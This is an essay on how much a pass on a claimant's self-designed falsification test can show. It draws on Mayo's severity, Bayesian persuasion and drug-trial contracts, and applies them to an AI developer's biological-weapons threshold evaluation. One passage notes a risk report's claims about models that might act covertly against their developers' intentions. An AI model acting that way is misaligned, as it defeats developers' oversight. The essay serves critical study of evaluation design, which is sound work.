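# When Researchers Write Their Own Falsification Tests: What Passing Them Can Show

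## What a falsification test is and what its author controls

A falsification test is an experiment or observation that could show a claim to be false. Its author states the claim, works out what should happen if it is true, and says which results would count against it. Very often, the author is also the person making the claim. Drug companies design trials of their own drugs, and AI companies design the pre-release tests of their own models. A test is self-written if the person or organization making the claim chose its content, its measure or its pass line (the number or rule that separates passing from failing). Other people then have to decide how much a pass should change their minds.

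In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a system card for its language model Claude Mythos 5.1. A system card is a developer's report on a new model's abilities, tests and safeguards. In the part of the card on weapons, Anthropic uses a threshold it has defined, called CB-2. A model crosses it if it "can functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" the lack of which now keeps people from developing new chemical and biological weapons. A well-resourced team could use such a model to get from design to deployment without recruiting one of the world's few leading specialists. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 does not cross the threshold.

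Anthropic had experts work through catastrophic scenarios with the model and rate its help from 0 to 4, where 4 meant rare insights of the kind a world-leading expert could offer. The biologists' median score was 2. In a tabletop exercise, biologists paired with language-model specialists devised a defence against an engineered crop disease. Anthropic also ran two automated tasks on biological sequences in partnership with Dyno Therapeutics. It concluded from the results that the model was weak at new ideas, poor at strategic judgement and prone to mistakes that only an expert would catch. Outside specialists did much of the scoring, but Anthropic built the model, wrote the threshold, picked the tests and decided that the results fell short of the threshold.

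The conclusion is probably right. The outside reviewers in *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agreed with it on the public evidence. When Anthropic reached the same verdict about the successor model in November, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. But both true and false claims can pass a poor test, so the pass has to be weighed separately from the claim.

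### Popper, Mayo and the severe test

The idea that a claim should face a test it might fail comes mainly from the philosopher Karl Popper, who set it out in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934). As a young man in Vienna, Popper noticed that followers of Freud and Adler could easily explain any behaviour. Either theory could account for both a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and a man who drowns trying to save a child. Einstein's general theory of relativity, by contrast, made a prediction that observation could contradict. It implied that starlight passing close to the Sun should bend by about 1.75 arcseconds, roughly twice the Newtonian figure, and the astronomers who photographed the eclipse of 1919 could have measured a different value. Popper held that if no result could contradict a theory, results that agree with it don't support it. He thought surviving a test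 showed only that a theory had stood up so far, not that it was probable.

This leaves open how hard the test has to be. A claim can be refutable in principle and still face a test that almost any claim would pass. The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo defines a test's severity as the probability that a claim would have failed the test if the claim were false.

Mayo (2026), in *Preregistration has a socio-epistemological and a logical rationale*, explains the idea through the ordinary significance test. A researcher observes an effect and asks how often the same method would have produced a smaller one if there were no real effect. If the answer is 99 times in 100 (a p-value of 0.01), the claim that the effect is real has passed with a severity of 0.99. That holds only if the researcher ran the test as described. Someone who makes twenty independent comparisons where no effect exists,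 each at the usual 5% level, has a 64% chance of at least one "significant" result (1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64). If that person reports only the significant result, the p-value is still low, but the claim has passed a much less severe test.

### What a pass is worth in numbers

The likelihood ratio puts a figure on how far a pass should move an observer. It is the probability of a pass if the claim is true, divided by the probability of a pass if the claim is false. Since a false claim either passes or fails, the bottom of that fraction is simply one minus the severity:

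likelihood ratio = P(pass | claim true) ÷ P(pass | claim false) = P(pass | claim true) ÷ (1 − severity)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a claim says a model lacks some dangerous ability. Before any testing, an observer thinks that of 100 models like this one, 80 lack the ability and 20 have it. The developer runs a demanding test that 76 of the 80 models without the ability would pass (95%), but only 2 of the 20 with it (10%). The severity is 0.9 and the likelihood ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.10, or 9.5. If the model passes, the observer multiplies the starting odds of 4 to 1 by this ratio and gets 38 to 1, a probability of about 97% that the model lacks the ability. Counting the models directly gives the same answer, because 78 pass and 76 of those lack the ability.

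If the developer uses an easier test that 16 of the 20 dangerous models would also pass, the likelihood ratio falls to 0.95 ÷ 0.80, or about 1.2. Ninety-two models pass, 76 of them harmless, so the observer who began 80% confident that the model was harmless ends 83% confident. In both cases the developer truthfully reports that the model passed. Low severity limits how much any pass can show, since even if every harmless model passed the easier test, the ratio would rise only to 1 ÷ 0.80, or 1.25.

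Mayo does not treat severity and likelihood ratios as equivalent, and the difference matters for self-written tests. Suppose a researcher keeps collecting data and stops as soon as the result looks good. Statisticians who hold that all the evidence lies in the likelihood of the data actually observed say that the reason for stopping is irrelevant. Mayo replies that stopping this way makes the researcher much more likely to find an effect that does not exist, so the same data are worse evidence. The dispute matters less for an outsider who hears only "it passed", because the outsider needs the probability that the claimant would report a pass if the claim were false, and that probability has to include every way the claimant could have reached a pass.

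### Five things the author controls

Whoever writes a test controls the wording of the claim, the measure that stands in for it, the threshold for passing, when these are fixed, and what happens after a failure. Each of these five choices can make a false claim more likely to pass, even if the author is honest. All five could have this effect in the Mythos 5.1 case.

The author first chooses the wording of the claim. CB-2 concerns whether a model can *substitute* for rare experts, which requires much more than helping. In the card for Mythos 5, an earlier model in the series, Anthropic judged that the model did not cross CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for previous models and added that without safeguards the model could significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors. A claim that Mythos 5 gives such actors no significant help would therefore have failed on the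 same evidence that let the CB-2 claim pass. There may be good reasons to draw the line at substitution, but that choice determined the result. Developers who want to advertise an ability are instead tempted to word the claim too broadly. *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. A high score supports the claim that a model can answer such questions, but some developers have cited it as proof of graduate-level scientific reasoning, which it largely does not support.

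The choice of measure matters because nobody will ask a team to build a weapon to see whether it works, so testers have to use proxies, which can be inaccurate. Two of the three chemists in the Mythos 5.1 exercise rated the model's help as comparable to a knowledgeable expert's, a 3 on the scale, while the third gave it 0. If one of the two had also given it 0, the median would have fallen from 3 to 0. Effort matters too, because CB-2 testing is a rule-out evaluation, one meant to show that a model *lacks* a dangerous capability, so poor performance by the model counts as a pass. A developer can therefore make a pass easier by putting less into elicitation, the prompts, tools, training and attempts used to get a model to show its full ability. In one of the automated tasks, on designing RNA sequences, human participants had two to three hours, while the model had a budget of two hours of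 tool use and one million tokens of text. The reviewers of the CB-2 decision estimated that this gave the humans between two and ten times the model's resources. They were not certain that this had held the model back, and they asked Anthropic to show how the score changes with a bigger budget.

Anthropic defines the pass line for CB-2 in words, so somebody has to judge whether a median of 2 out of 4 amounts to "functionally substitute". A line at 4 would let almost any model through, whereas a line at 2 would have caught this one. Mowshowitz raised the same problem about the next model, Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that teams would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their submissions without it, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, and Mowshowitz objected that Anthropic had not made clear what higher number would have triggered the threshold. Numerical lines can also be lax. For the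 lower threshold, CB-1, which covers help with already known weapons, Anthropic tested whether a model can design DNA fragments that slip past the screening of gene-synthesis companies. Even the "low concern" level required success on all five criteria for all ten pathogens. Mythos 5.1 succeeded on one pathogen, but a model that succeeded on nine would also have stayed below the line.

An example from the logician John Venn in 1866 shows why it matters when the author fixes these things. A man fired at a barn door, drew a small chalk target around the bullet hole, and then showed off the hole in its centre. Anthropic did not set the CB-2 threshold to fit Mythos 5.1 in this way, but it has changed the threshold. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated CB-2 threshold among the changes to the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which is a frontier safety framework (a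 developer's published statement of which capabilities trigger which safeguards). ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks changes in companies' documents, lists the change under version 3.3 of the policy and labels it a clarification. The change came before the Mythos 5.1 card, but after Anthropic had tested a series of earlier models for the same kind of danger.

Late choices are not always bad. Mayo once worked out what had dented a 1976 Camaro by looking for a car whose tail fin fitted the dent. The hypothesis came from the data, but it was still well tested because practically no other kind of fin could have left that mark. A late choice threatens a test's severity when the author could have found some hypothesis to fit almost any data.

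After a failure, a claimant can accept the result, run the test again, decide that it was never a good measure, or let other evidence outweigh it. Anthropic ran a tabletop exercise to see whether generalist biologists with AI help could match world-leading specialists, and it came close to a bad result. The graders could not reliably tell the specialists' submissions from the generalists', and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic accepted that generalists had largely overcome the expertise gap in this scenario, noted that specialists kept a modest edge, and held to its overall conclusion. Anthropic may well have weighed the evidence soundly, since the specialists were plant pathologists and the task was defensive. But the exercise tested the CB-2 claim only to the extent that some result would have overturned the claim.

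An author's incentive to write an easy test also depends on the consequences of failing it. If a developer will add safeguards either way, it has less to gain from an easy test. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 the same expanded restrictions on dual-use biology research that it had chosen for Mythos 5, although it judged that neither model crossed CB-2. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* notes that Mythos 5 received these protections before it had crossed the threshold. Authors also do not always bend a test in their own favour. Anthropic plans to drop the DNA-screening test, on which its model looked reassuringly weak, because it doubts that the scores show much about whether the designs would work.

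### Why psychology has evidence on this

Psychologists were writing their own tests long before AI companies were. In the 2010s, they discovered that many published findings, in psychology and neighbouring fields, did not reappear when other researchers repeated the studies. This became known as the replication crisis. The best-known result came from the Open Science Collaboration, a group of 270 contributors who repeated 100 studies from three psychology journals, using the original materials where they could. *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Nosek, Aarts and colleagues, 2015) reported that 97% of the original studies had statistically significant results, compared with 36% of the replications. The effects in the replications were on average half as large as in the original studies. If the original effects had all been real and as large as first reported, about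 89 replications should have produced significant results, but 35 did.

A failed replication does not prove the original wrong, because conditions differ and the repeat can miss a real effect. Still, a gap of that size needs explaining, and the possible causes Nosek and colleagues named include selective reporting and selective analysis, both of which a test's author controls. The problem extends beyond psychology. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), researchers tried to replicate 274 claims from papers published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018, and succeeded with 151 (55%). Researchers in the affected fields responded by changing how they write tests, for instance through preregistration, a time-stamped record of hypotheses, methods and decision rules made before anyone sees the results. They then studied whether the changes worked, so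 they have data on a question that AI developers have only recently begun to face.

### Two kinds of AI safety claim

"Mythos 5.1 does not cross CB-2" is an evaluation result. It concerns one model, tested in a particular way at a particular time, and another team with access to the model could in principle repeat the evaluation and get a different result.

A risk model describes the steps by which an AI system could cause serious harm, and sometimes gives their probabilities. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* describes a search for scenarios in which the model could give meaningful help to people seeking chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company drew on public literature, case studies, expert surveys and its own staff's judgement, and it calls the resulting estimates of harm "highly uncertain" because historical data is so scarce. Anthropic's August report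 makes a longer argument, based on eight numbered claims, about models that might act against their developers' intentions in high-stakes settings. One claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which testers can at least probe. Another is that the company's threat modelling is sufficient, and it is much harder to think of an experiment that would refute that.

The two kinds of claim depend on each other. CB-2 includes a risk model in which scarce expertise is the main barrier to new weapons of this sort. If the main barrier were something else, such as money or laboratory access, an AI model could pass the most severe test of whether it replaces experts and still make an attack more likely by another route. The evaluation result would be correct, but people would learn little from it about the danger they ran the test to assess.

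## How much a pass tells when the claimant designs the test

There is a respectable argument that a pass should not count for less simply because the claimant wrote the test. Suppose a developer publishes the questions, the scoring, the number of attempts and the pass line, and anyone can work out from these how often harmless and dangerous models would pass. The likelihood ratio would be the same if a regulator or a rival company had written the same test. Once people who have to act on the result, such as regulators or customers, know the error rates, they learn nothing more about the model from knowing who wrote the test.

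Philosophers have argued since the nineteenth century about a related question, whether it matters if a scientist thought of a hypothesis before or after seeing the evidence. William Whewell believed a theory deserved special credit for predicting facts in advance. John Stuart Mill thought such predictions would mainly impress the uninformed, and John Maynard Keynes later called the order of events "quite irrelevant". For Mill and Keynes, support depended only on how the hypothesis and the evidence fitted together. Mayo (1996), in *Severe Tests and Novel Evidence*, argued that the history of a hypothesis matters only when it changes how easily a false hypothesis could have passed the test.

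### Claims built from the evidence that tests them

Mayo came to this view through the dented Camaro. The search for what made the dent was certain to end in a hypothesis that fitted it, but very unlikely to end in a false one. Mayo therefore separates the chance that a procedure passes some hypothesis from the chance that it passes a false one, because only false passes do harm.

A DNA search works the same way. When police have no suspect, they compare DNA from the crime scene with every profile in a database, and the search gives them both a name and the evidence against that person. In *Preregistration has a socio-epistemological and a logical rationale*, Mayo supposes that the laboratory almost never declares a false match or misses a true one. Almost anyone other than the criminal would then fail to match, so the match is good evidence even though nobody named the suspect beforehand.

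The strength of a database match as evidence depends on how many people were searched. In an invented example, a database holds a million innocent people, each with a one in a billion chance of matching by accident. A search would produce a false match about once in 1,000 searches. If each person's chance were one in a million, a search would produce at least one false match 63% of the time. Reporting only the odds for a single comparison would be accurate but badly misleading, so a full description of a test has to include how its author arrived at the result.

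Mayo (2008), in *How to Discount Double-Counting When It Counts*, calls these the computed and the actual error rates. Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober had objected that Mayo's approach could not tell good cases from bad. They imagined Marsha, who measures her desk with a tape, reads 150 centimetres and concludes that it is between 149 and 151 centimetres wide. Her claim would have fitted her reading whatever the width, so it might seem that the claim had faced no test. Mayo answers that if the desk had been 200 centimetres wide, Marsha would have said 200, which is what a good procedure should produce, so her computed and actual error rates are the same.

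A test's computed and actual error rates differ when the researcher stops collecting data as soon as the result looks good. If the data are normally distributed, the true value is zero, and the researcher keeps collecting without limit until a 95% confidence interval excludes zero, the computed error rate is 5% but the actual rate is 100%.

The astronomers who tested Einstein's prediction in 1919 also used their data twice, first to correct for effects such as changes of focus in the eclipse photographs and then to estimate how far the starlight had bent. The expedition to Sobral in Brazil got 1.98 arcseconds, with a standard error of 0.18, and the one to Principe, off West Africa, got 1.61, with a standard error of 0.45. Newton's theory implied 0.87, about six standard errors below the Sobral result. To check that the apparatus had not caused the shift, the astronomers photographed a different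 field of stars at the same altitude and found no appreciable displacement. A sceptic could examine that check regardless of their opinion of Arthur Eddington, who led the Principe expedition.

Iseda, in *Use-Novelty, Severity, and a Systematic Neglect of Relevant Alternatives*, accepts that evidence can sometimes severely test a hypothesis built from it, but denies that severity matches our intuitions about good tests better than the older rule against using evidence twice. Still, Mayo's cases seem to show that a claim can pass a good test even when the claimant fitted it to the evidence. If so, a test isn't bad merely because the claimant wrote it.

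### Why the author's interest still matters

Readers rarely know the error rates. Anyone can look at how tail fins differ, and laboratories can measure how often unrelated people share a DNA profile. But to measure how often dangerous AI models would pass a safety test, a developer would need models already known to be dangerous in the relevant way, and for the most serious dangers hardly any exist. Readers therefore have to estimate the error rates, and it is reasonable for their estimates to depend on what the author stood to gain.

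The two tests in the previous section's numerical example show how much this can matter. Of dangerous models, 10% would pass the demanding test and 80% the easy one, while 95% of harmless models would pass either. Suppose a reader who is 80% confident that a model is harmless hears that it passed, but not which test the developer used. If the reader thinks a disinterested author would write the demanding test nine times out of ten, a dangerous model's overall chance of passing is 17% (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.8), and the pass raises the reader's confidence to about 96%. If the reader thinks an author with a product to sell would write the easy test half the time, that chance is 45%, and the pass raises the reader's confidence only to 89%. A reader who examined the test and found it was the demanding one would end at 97%, whoever had written it.

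The author's stake in the result works as a stand-in for information about the test. Mayo gives the example of the 1993 World Trade Center bombing in New York. Within 24 hours, nineteen callers had claimed responsibility, all of them after the first news reports. Within a week, investigators had used a number on a mangled piece of chassis to identify the man who rented the van that carried the bomb. Both the callers and the investigators had fitted their claims to facts they already knew. But anyone could phone in a claim, whereas a van unconnected to the attack would be very unlikely to leave part of its chassis in the wreckage.

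A claimant's interest in the outcome can also affect a result after the test is written. The physicist Steven Weinberg pointed out that people distrust theorists who adjust a theory to fit known facts, but experimenters who test a prediction usually know what result the theory predicts. Mayo agrees that reading the results leaves as much room for error as choosing the hypothesis. So readers may not be able to learn the actual error rate from a published test plan, and Rubin (2025) disputes that preregistration always helps them judge a test's severity.

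### Bayesian persuasion

Even if the developer has to disclose everything, so that readers know the test's error rates, the developer can still gain by choosing those rates. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) illustrates this with a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor decides which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order, but must report the outcome in full. The judge knows how the investigation was designed and convicts only if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Only 30% of defendants are guilty, yet the prosecutor can design an investigation that leads the judge to convict 60%.

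The same numbers apply to a safety claim. Suppose 300 of 1,000 AI models are safe, neither the developer nor the reader knows which, and the reader will approve any model that is at least 50% likely to be safe. The reader would approve none of them without a test, and only the 300 safe ones with a perfect test. The developer wants as many approvals as possible, and does best with a test that passes all 300 safe models and 300 of the 700 unsafe ones (3/7, or about 43%). Half of the 600 models that pass are safe, so a pass raises the reader's belief that a model is safe from 30% to 50%, which is just enough for the reader to approve all 600.

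The developer can't do better than this. If one more unsafe model passed, fewer than half of the passing models would be safe, and the reader would reject them all. Failing more unsafe models would only reduce the number of approvals. Failing safe models would reduce it too, because each safe model that passes allows one unsafe model to be approved with it. The reader therefore learns far more from a failure than from a pass, because every model that fails is unsafe, but only half of those that pass are.

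The developer's test gives the reader true information, but using it correctly does not lead to more right decisions on average. A decision counts as right if the reader approves a safe model or refuses an unsafe one. By refusing every model without any test, the reader would be right 700 times out of 1,000. With the test, the reader rightly refuses the 400 models that fail and rightly approves 300 of the 600 that pass, which is also 700. The reader would have refused the failing models anyway, and a pass is only just strong enough evidence to make approving as good as refusing.

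The test brings no gain because the developer has set the error rate so that a pass raises the reader's belief just to the point of approval. The reader's average belief also stays at 0.3, since it ends at 0.5 for 60% of models and at zero for the other 40%, but the average would stay the same under any test, even a perfect one, as long as the reader updates correctly.

A reader who demands more gets a better test. Write *p* for the share of models that are safe and *t* for the belief at which the reader approves. If *p* is below *t*, the developer's best test gives:

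share of unsafe models that pass = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *t*)/*t*

share of all models that pass = *p*/*t*

If the reader approves a model only when the probability that it is safe is at least 0.9, the first formula puts the share of unsafe models that pass at 3/7 × 1/9, or about 4.8%. All 300 safe models and about 33 unsafe ones pass, so a third of all models pass and 90% of those are safe. The likelihood ratio of a pass rises from 2.3 to 21. The reader still gains nothing by their own standards, because someone who requires 90% confidence counts one wrong approval as canceling out nine right ones, and 33 wrong approvals therefore cancel out the 300 right ones. But people who could be harmed by an unsafe model are much better off with 33 on the market than with 300.

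The reader can therefore make more correct decisions by committing to a higher bar than they need. Suppose 50% confidence would satisfy the reader, but they can announce a bar of 90% and stick to it. The developer then writes the harder test, and the reader decides correctly about 967 times out of 1,000 instead of 700. The announcement has to be binding, because if the developer offered a test that raised the reader's confidence only to 60%, the reader would be tempted to approve anyway.

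A reader who is already confident is the least likely to get a useful test. If 80% of models are safe and the reader approves any model that is at least 50% likely to be safe, the reader will approve without any evidence. The developer then does best with a test that every model passes, because informative evidence could only reduce approvals.

### What the model assumes

Both sides have to know the prior, which is that 30% of models are safe. A reader who wrongly thought half were safe would be 70% confident after a pass on the first test, when the right figure is 50%. A reader who started from 20% would reach only about 37% and refuse, so the developer would have to write a harder test. *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) extends the analysis to people who start from different beliefs. That is closer to the situation with AI, where nobody has a count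 of safe and unsafe models and people disagree widely about the risk.

The reader must also see which test the developer chose. Otherwise, a developer could promise that 3/7 of unsafe models would pass and then use a test that all of them would pass. A reader who expected this would ignore the result, keep the probability that the model is safe at 0.3, and refuse every model. Even safe models could then no longer earn approval, so a developer may have good reason to let outsiders inspect its tests.

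Finally, the developer has to report every result. Suppose an unsafe model has a 3/7 chance of passing on each run, independently, and the developer runs the test up to three times and reports only a pass. An unsafe model now passes 81% of the time (1 − (4/7)³). A pass raises a reader's belief that the model is safe to only about 0.35 if the reader knows about the extra runs, but to 0.5 if the reader doesn't. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the developer gains nothing by hiding results if the reader knows which test the developer ran and can verify any reported result, because the reader can then treat silence as a bad result. The problem arises when the reader doesn't know about other tests or repeat runs.

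Kamenica and Gentzkow think these conditions hold roughly in some real cases. American prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favours the accused, under the Supreme Court's decision in *Brady v. Maryland* (1963). The major medical journals will consider a randomised trial only if its researchers registered it publicly before enrolling any patients. The model is also useful where the conditions fail, because it shows that no other way of communicating would get the developer more than 60% approval from a reader who understood the situation and reasoned correctly.

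The developer in this analysis knows no more than the reader about whether its model is safe. Real developers usually know more, from internal research and early trials, and their choice of test can reveal some of what they know. A developer who is 90% sure that its model is safe expects a 10% chance of failing a perfect test, while one who is only 20% sure expects an 80% chance. The confident developer therefore risks less by choosing a demanding test, and can do so to distinguish itself from less confident ones. If a developer chose an easy test, a reader would suspect that it had doubts even before seeing the result.

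Jiang (2024), in *Costly Persuasion by a Partially Informed Sender*, worked out when this reasoning holds. It already held in earlier models where testing cost nothing, and Jiang adds costs that can differ for good and bad news. In a drug trial, bad news may cost more because the company has to give existing drugs to patients who don't recover. If good news is not too much more expensive than bad, every developer except the least confident chooses a more informative test than it would if everyone knew its private information, and the choice reveals how confident it is. But if good news is much more expensive, as it might be for an entrepreneur who pays engineers a bonus for each prototype feature that works, a demanding test is especially costly for confident developers, because they expect more good news. Developers with different beliefs may then choose the same test, and the reader can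 end up with less information than if the developer had no private information.

Developers may also know which tests are possible and keep quiet about the inconvenient ones. *Screening for Choice Sets* (Gan and Li, 2026) studies a decision maker who can use a test only if the other side reveals that it exists, but who can check any test once it is revealed. The decision maker does best by committing in advance to a rule for responding to what the other side offers. If the decision maker knew which tests the other side could run, the rule would be to respond to any concealment with the worst outcome available without the hidden tests. Usually the decision maker doesn't know, and the best rule then sometimes gives the same reward for offering a wider range of tests as for a narrower one. That can be enough to get tests revealed, since the other side has no reason to hide a test if it loses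 nothing by revealing it.

### Cheap tests and large prizes

In the persuasion model, the mix of safe and unsafe models is fixed before anyone writes a test. In practice, the test and the reward for passing it affect who chooses to take it. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) describes a regulator (the principal) and a drug company (the agent) that knows whether its drug works. A trial costs $10 million. An effective drug wins approval 80% of the time and an ineffective one 5% of the time.

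Suppose a drug trial costs $10 million, and ineffective drugs pass 5% of the time and effective ones 80%. If approval is worth $100 million, a company with an ineffective drug can expect $5 million from a trial, so it doesn't run one, and every approved drug works. If approval is worth $1 billion, the same company can expect $50 million, a profit of $40 million, so it runs the trial. If there are 20 ineffective drugs for each effective one, an average of one ineffective drug is approved for every 0.8 effective ones, so 56% of approved drugs don't work.

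The regulator has used the same test throughout, with a likelihood ratio of 16, but the larger prize has changed the share of bad drugs among those that companies submit. This is a further problem for the argument that disclosed error rates are all a reader needs. Readers can use those rates to calculate how far a pass should shift the odds, but they also need the starting odds, which depend on who had a reason to take the test. The regulator can deal with the larger prize by tightening the pass line. If only 0.5% of ineffective drugs could win approval, a company with an ineffective drug would have an expected revenue of $5 million from a trial that costs $10 million, and would again choose not to run it.

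Bates and colleagues turn this into a contract. The regulator publishes a menu of payment rules, each of which says how much profit the company may make for each possible trial result. The company chooses a rule, pays for the trial, and receives a licence to earn up to the amount that its result allows. Writing *f*(*Z*) for the licence earned by result *Z*, and *C* for the cost of the trial, the condition on every rule is:

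expected value of *f*(*Z*), if the drug is ineffective ≤ *C*

A company that knows its drug doesn't work then can't expect to profit from testing it. If the licence is a single prize *R* for passing, the condition requires that an ineffective drug's chance of passing be no more than *C*/*R*, which is 10% for the $100 million prize and 1% for the $1 billion one. The licence's value divided by the cost of the test is an e-value, a measure of evidence that averages at most 1 when there is no real effect. It works like the payout on a fair bet: for a $10 million stake, a result that an ineffective drug would produce one time in 20 can earn a licence worth up to $200 million, and a one-in-1,000 result can earn one worth up to $10 billion.

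Bates and colleagues prove that a regulator who doesn't know how many drugs are ineffective, and wants the best worst-case result, should use only rules that meet this condition. Any other rule lets some ineffective drugs make a profit, and if there are enough of them, they will outweigh the good ones.

Under this scheme, the regulator can safely let the company set its own threshold for passing. The company can propose any payment rule, and the regulator only needs to check that the rule meets the condition. A company with a good drug and a market worth *R* will choose an all-or-nothing test that an ineffective drug would pass with probability *C*/*R*, because that gives its own drug the best chance. The company therefore chooses a stricter test when the market is larger.

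Bates and colleagues also calculated what a company could expect from testing a drug it knew to be a placebo under three simplified versions of the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) procedures. They assumed the final trials cost $50 million in total.

| Requirement for approval | Placebo's chance of approval | Expected gain if approval is worth $1bn | $10bn | $100bn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
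| Two successful trials | 0.0625% | −$49m | −$44m | +$13m |
| One trial with a stricter pass line | 0.5% | −$45m | $0 | +$450m |
| At least one success in two trials | 4.94% | −$1m | +$444m | +$4.9bn |

The usual requirement of two successful trials deters companies from testing placebos unless the potential profit is enormous. The loosest standard considered is well below what the FDA normally requires, but the agency did approve aducanumab after one trial with a statistically significant result and one without. The calculations leave out lawsuits, damage to a company's reputation and insurers' refusal to pay for a doubtful drug, all of which make testing a placebo less attractive.

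The condition is harder to apply to AI. In a made-up example where a round of safety tests costs $5 million and releasing the model is worth $1 billion, a developer who knew the model was dangerous would be better off not taking the tests only if its chance of passing were below 0.5%. Nobody can currently measure a pass rate that small for the most serious dangers. Liability for later harm would reduce the value of a false pass and relax the requirement, as it does for drugs.

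The assumption that companies know whether their drugs work is also too strong, since most only have a hunch. Shi, Bates and Wainwright (2024), in *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents*, point out that a company's decision to run a trial is evidence of how confident it is. In the example with a $10 million trial and a $100 million prize, a company needs at least a 10% chance of approval to break even, so it must think its drug has at least about a 7% chance of working. Up to 47% of approvals could still be mistaken. If the prize were $20 million, the company would have to be at least 60% confident that its drug works, and no more than 4% of approvals would be mistaken. With the $1 billion prize, even a drug that almost certainly doesn't work is worth testing, so the decision to test reveals nothing about the company's confidence. These figures assume that companies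 care only about expected profit, and those that dislike risk need more confidence before they will pay for a trial.

Stricter tests also keep out good drugs. In *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*, Hossain, Chen and Chen (2025) model companies that choose the size of their trials, and they count effective drugs that never reach the market as a loss. They show that once the pass line reaches a critical level, applying is no longer worthwhile for companies with ineffective drugs. Making the test stricter than that has no further benefit in their model, because those companies have already dropped out, and it discourages companies whose drugs work but would earn little.

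Using rough public figures for cancer drugs, heart drugs and vaccines, Hossain and colleagues found that the common p-value limit of 0.05 is about right for drugs with typical revenues. For a cancer drug that would earn about $5 billion, they put the limit much looser, between 0.1 and 0.2. But Bates and colleagues worry that looser standards would attract trials of unpromising drugs.

Much of this disagreement seems to come from what each group counts as the cost of a test. Hossain and colleagues include research and development, which brings the typical fixed cost of a cancer drug to about $650 million, or 13% of $5 billion. Bates and colleagues count only the $50 million for the final trials, or 1%. The larger figure is right for a company deciding whether to start developing a drug. But a company that already has a failed candidate has spent the research money, so only the cost of the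 trials can deter it. Bates and colleagues describe a seemingly endless supply of abandoned candidates, which is a good reason to prefer the lower figure when setting a pass line meant to stop bluffing.

All these calculations treat the trial as a single event, but real trials run for months or years, and companies look at the results as they come in. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) extends the contract to a company that can stop whenever it likes. As the researcher with the confidence interval showed, an ordinary significance test doesn't protect against someone who waits to stop until the results happen to look good. Chugg and colleagues prove that if the company receives its reward at the end, the contract deters ineffective drugs under every stopping rule only if the reward divided by the entry cost is an e-process. An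 e-process is a running score of the evidence whose expected value for an ineffective drug is at most 1, no matter when the company stops.

A regulator can also allow sales in stages, for example to a few patients first and to more as the evidence builds up. An ineffective drug has at most a 1 in 10 chance of ever reaching a score of 10, and at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever reaching 100. With an entry cost of $10 million, the regulator could offer $50 million in sales at a score of 10 and another $500 million at 100. Each offer is worth at most $5 million on average to a company whose drug doesn't work, so together they are worth no more than the entry cost. The company pays that cost once, at the start, and pays nothing for further rounds of data. In Bates and colleagues' own version for trials with several rounds, the company pays for each round, but the regulator has to fix the maximum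 number of rounds in advance.

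## Evidence that the designer's choices and interests change the result

The theory of self-chosen tests assumes that an author can greatly change the chance of a pass by choosing one reasonable-looking test over another. Psychologists have checked this by giving the same questions to many research teams. In *Crowdsourcing Hypothesis Tests*, Landy, Jia and colleagues (2020) took five hypotheses about moral judgement, negotiation and prejudice, each supported by one unpublished study. They recruited 15 teams to design experiments, with up to 13 teams contributing to each hypothesis. The organisers withheld the original methods and results from teams that had not produced them, and worded the questions neutrally to avoid steering teams towards a particular answer. This produced 64 versions of the five tests, including the original studies.

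About 7,500 Americans then took one randomly chosen version of the test for each hypothesis. The organisers later repeated the exercise with about 7,500 more. Because the assignment was random, differences in results between versions could not come from teams recruiting different kinds of people.

For four of the five hypotheses, different teams' designs gave statistically significant effects in opposite directions. In the second sample, this happened for three of the five. The table gives average effects in standard deviations, except in the last row, which gives correlations. The final column shows how much of the spread between designs in the first sample could be due to chance differences in who took which version.

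| Hypothesis | Average effect, first sample | Average effect, second sample | Spread due to chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most people admit to automatic prejudices | 0.07 | −0.07 | 1% |
| Extreme opening offers reduce trust | 1.04 | 0.60 | 2% |
| People morally praise those who work without needing the money | 0.33 | 0.24 | 6% |
| Breaking a league's rules matters more than breaking the law in judgements of doping | 0.07 | 0.03 | 12% |
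| People who judge by moral rules rather than outcomes are happier | 0.06 | 0.03 | 24% |

Landy and colleagues concluded that the evidence supported only two of the five hypotheses, those about trust and needless work. Even a supported hypothesis could fail under a reasonable design. If the true effects for needless work follow a bell curve with the spread seen in the first sample, about one design in seven would show people thinking *less* of someone who keeps working after getting rich.

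The hypothesis under test explained about 40% of the variation in effect sizes, although that figure is rough because there were only five hypotheses (95% confidence interval 15% to 86%). The team's identity explained none of it, so a team that found a large effect on one question was no more likely to find one on another. After Landy and colleagues allowed for both, chance could account for only about 3% of the remaining variation, so nearly all of it must come from particular choices within each design, such as the scenario, the wording and the scale.

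With the two samples combined, all five original designs reproduced the original effect, although only two of the five hypotheses held up across everyone's designs. Someone who checked the other three by repeating the original experiment would have confirmed them. In the study of prejudice, for example, the original researchers had asked whether people "sometimes" have prejudiced gut reactions they can't prevent, and about three-quarters of students agreed. Landy and colleagues later suspected that hedges like "sometimes" had made it easy to agree. This doesn't show that the original researchers rigged anything. The organisers had picked hypotheses that had already passed a test, so the original designs were bound to be among the more favourable ones, but published claims are selected in much the same way.

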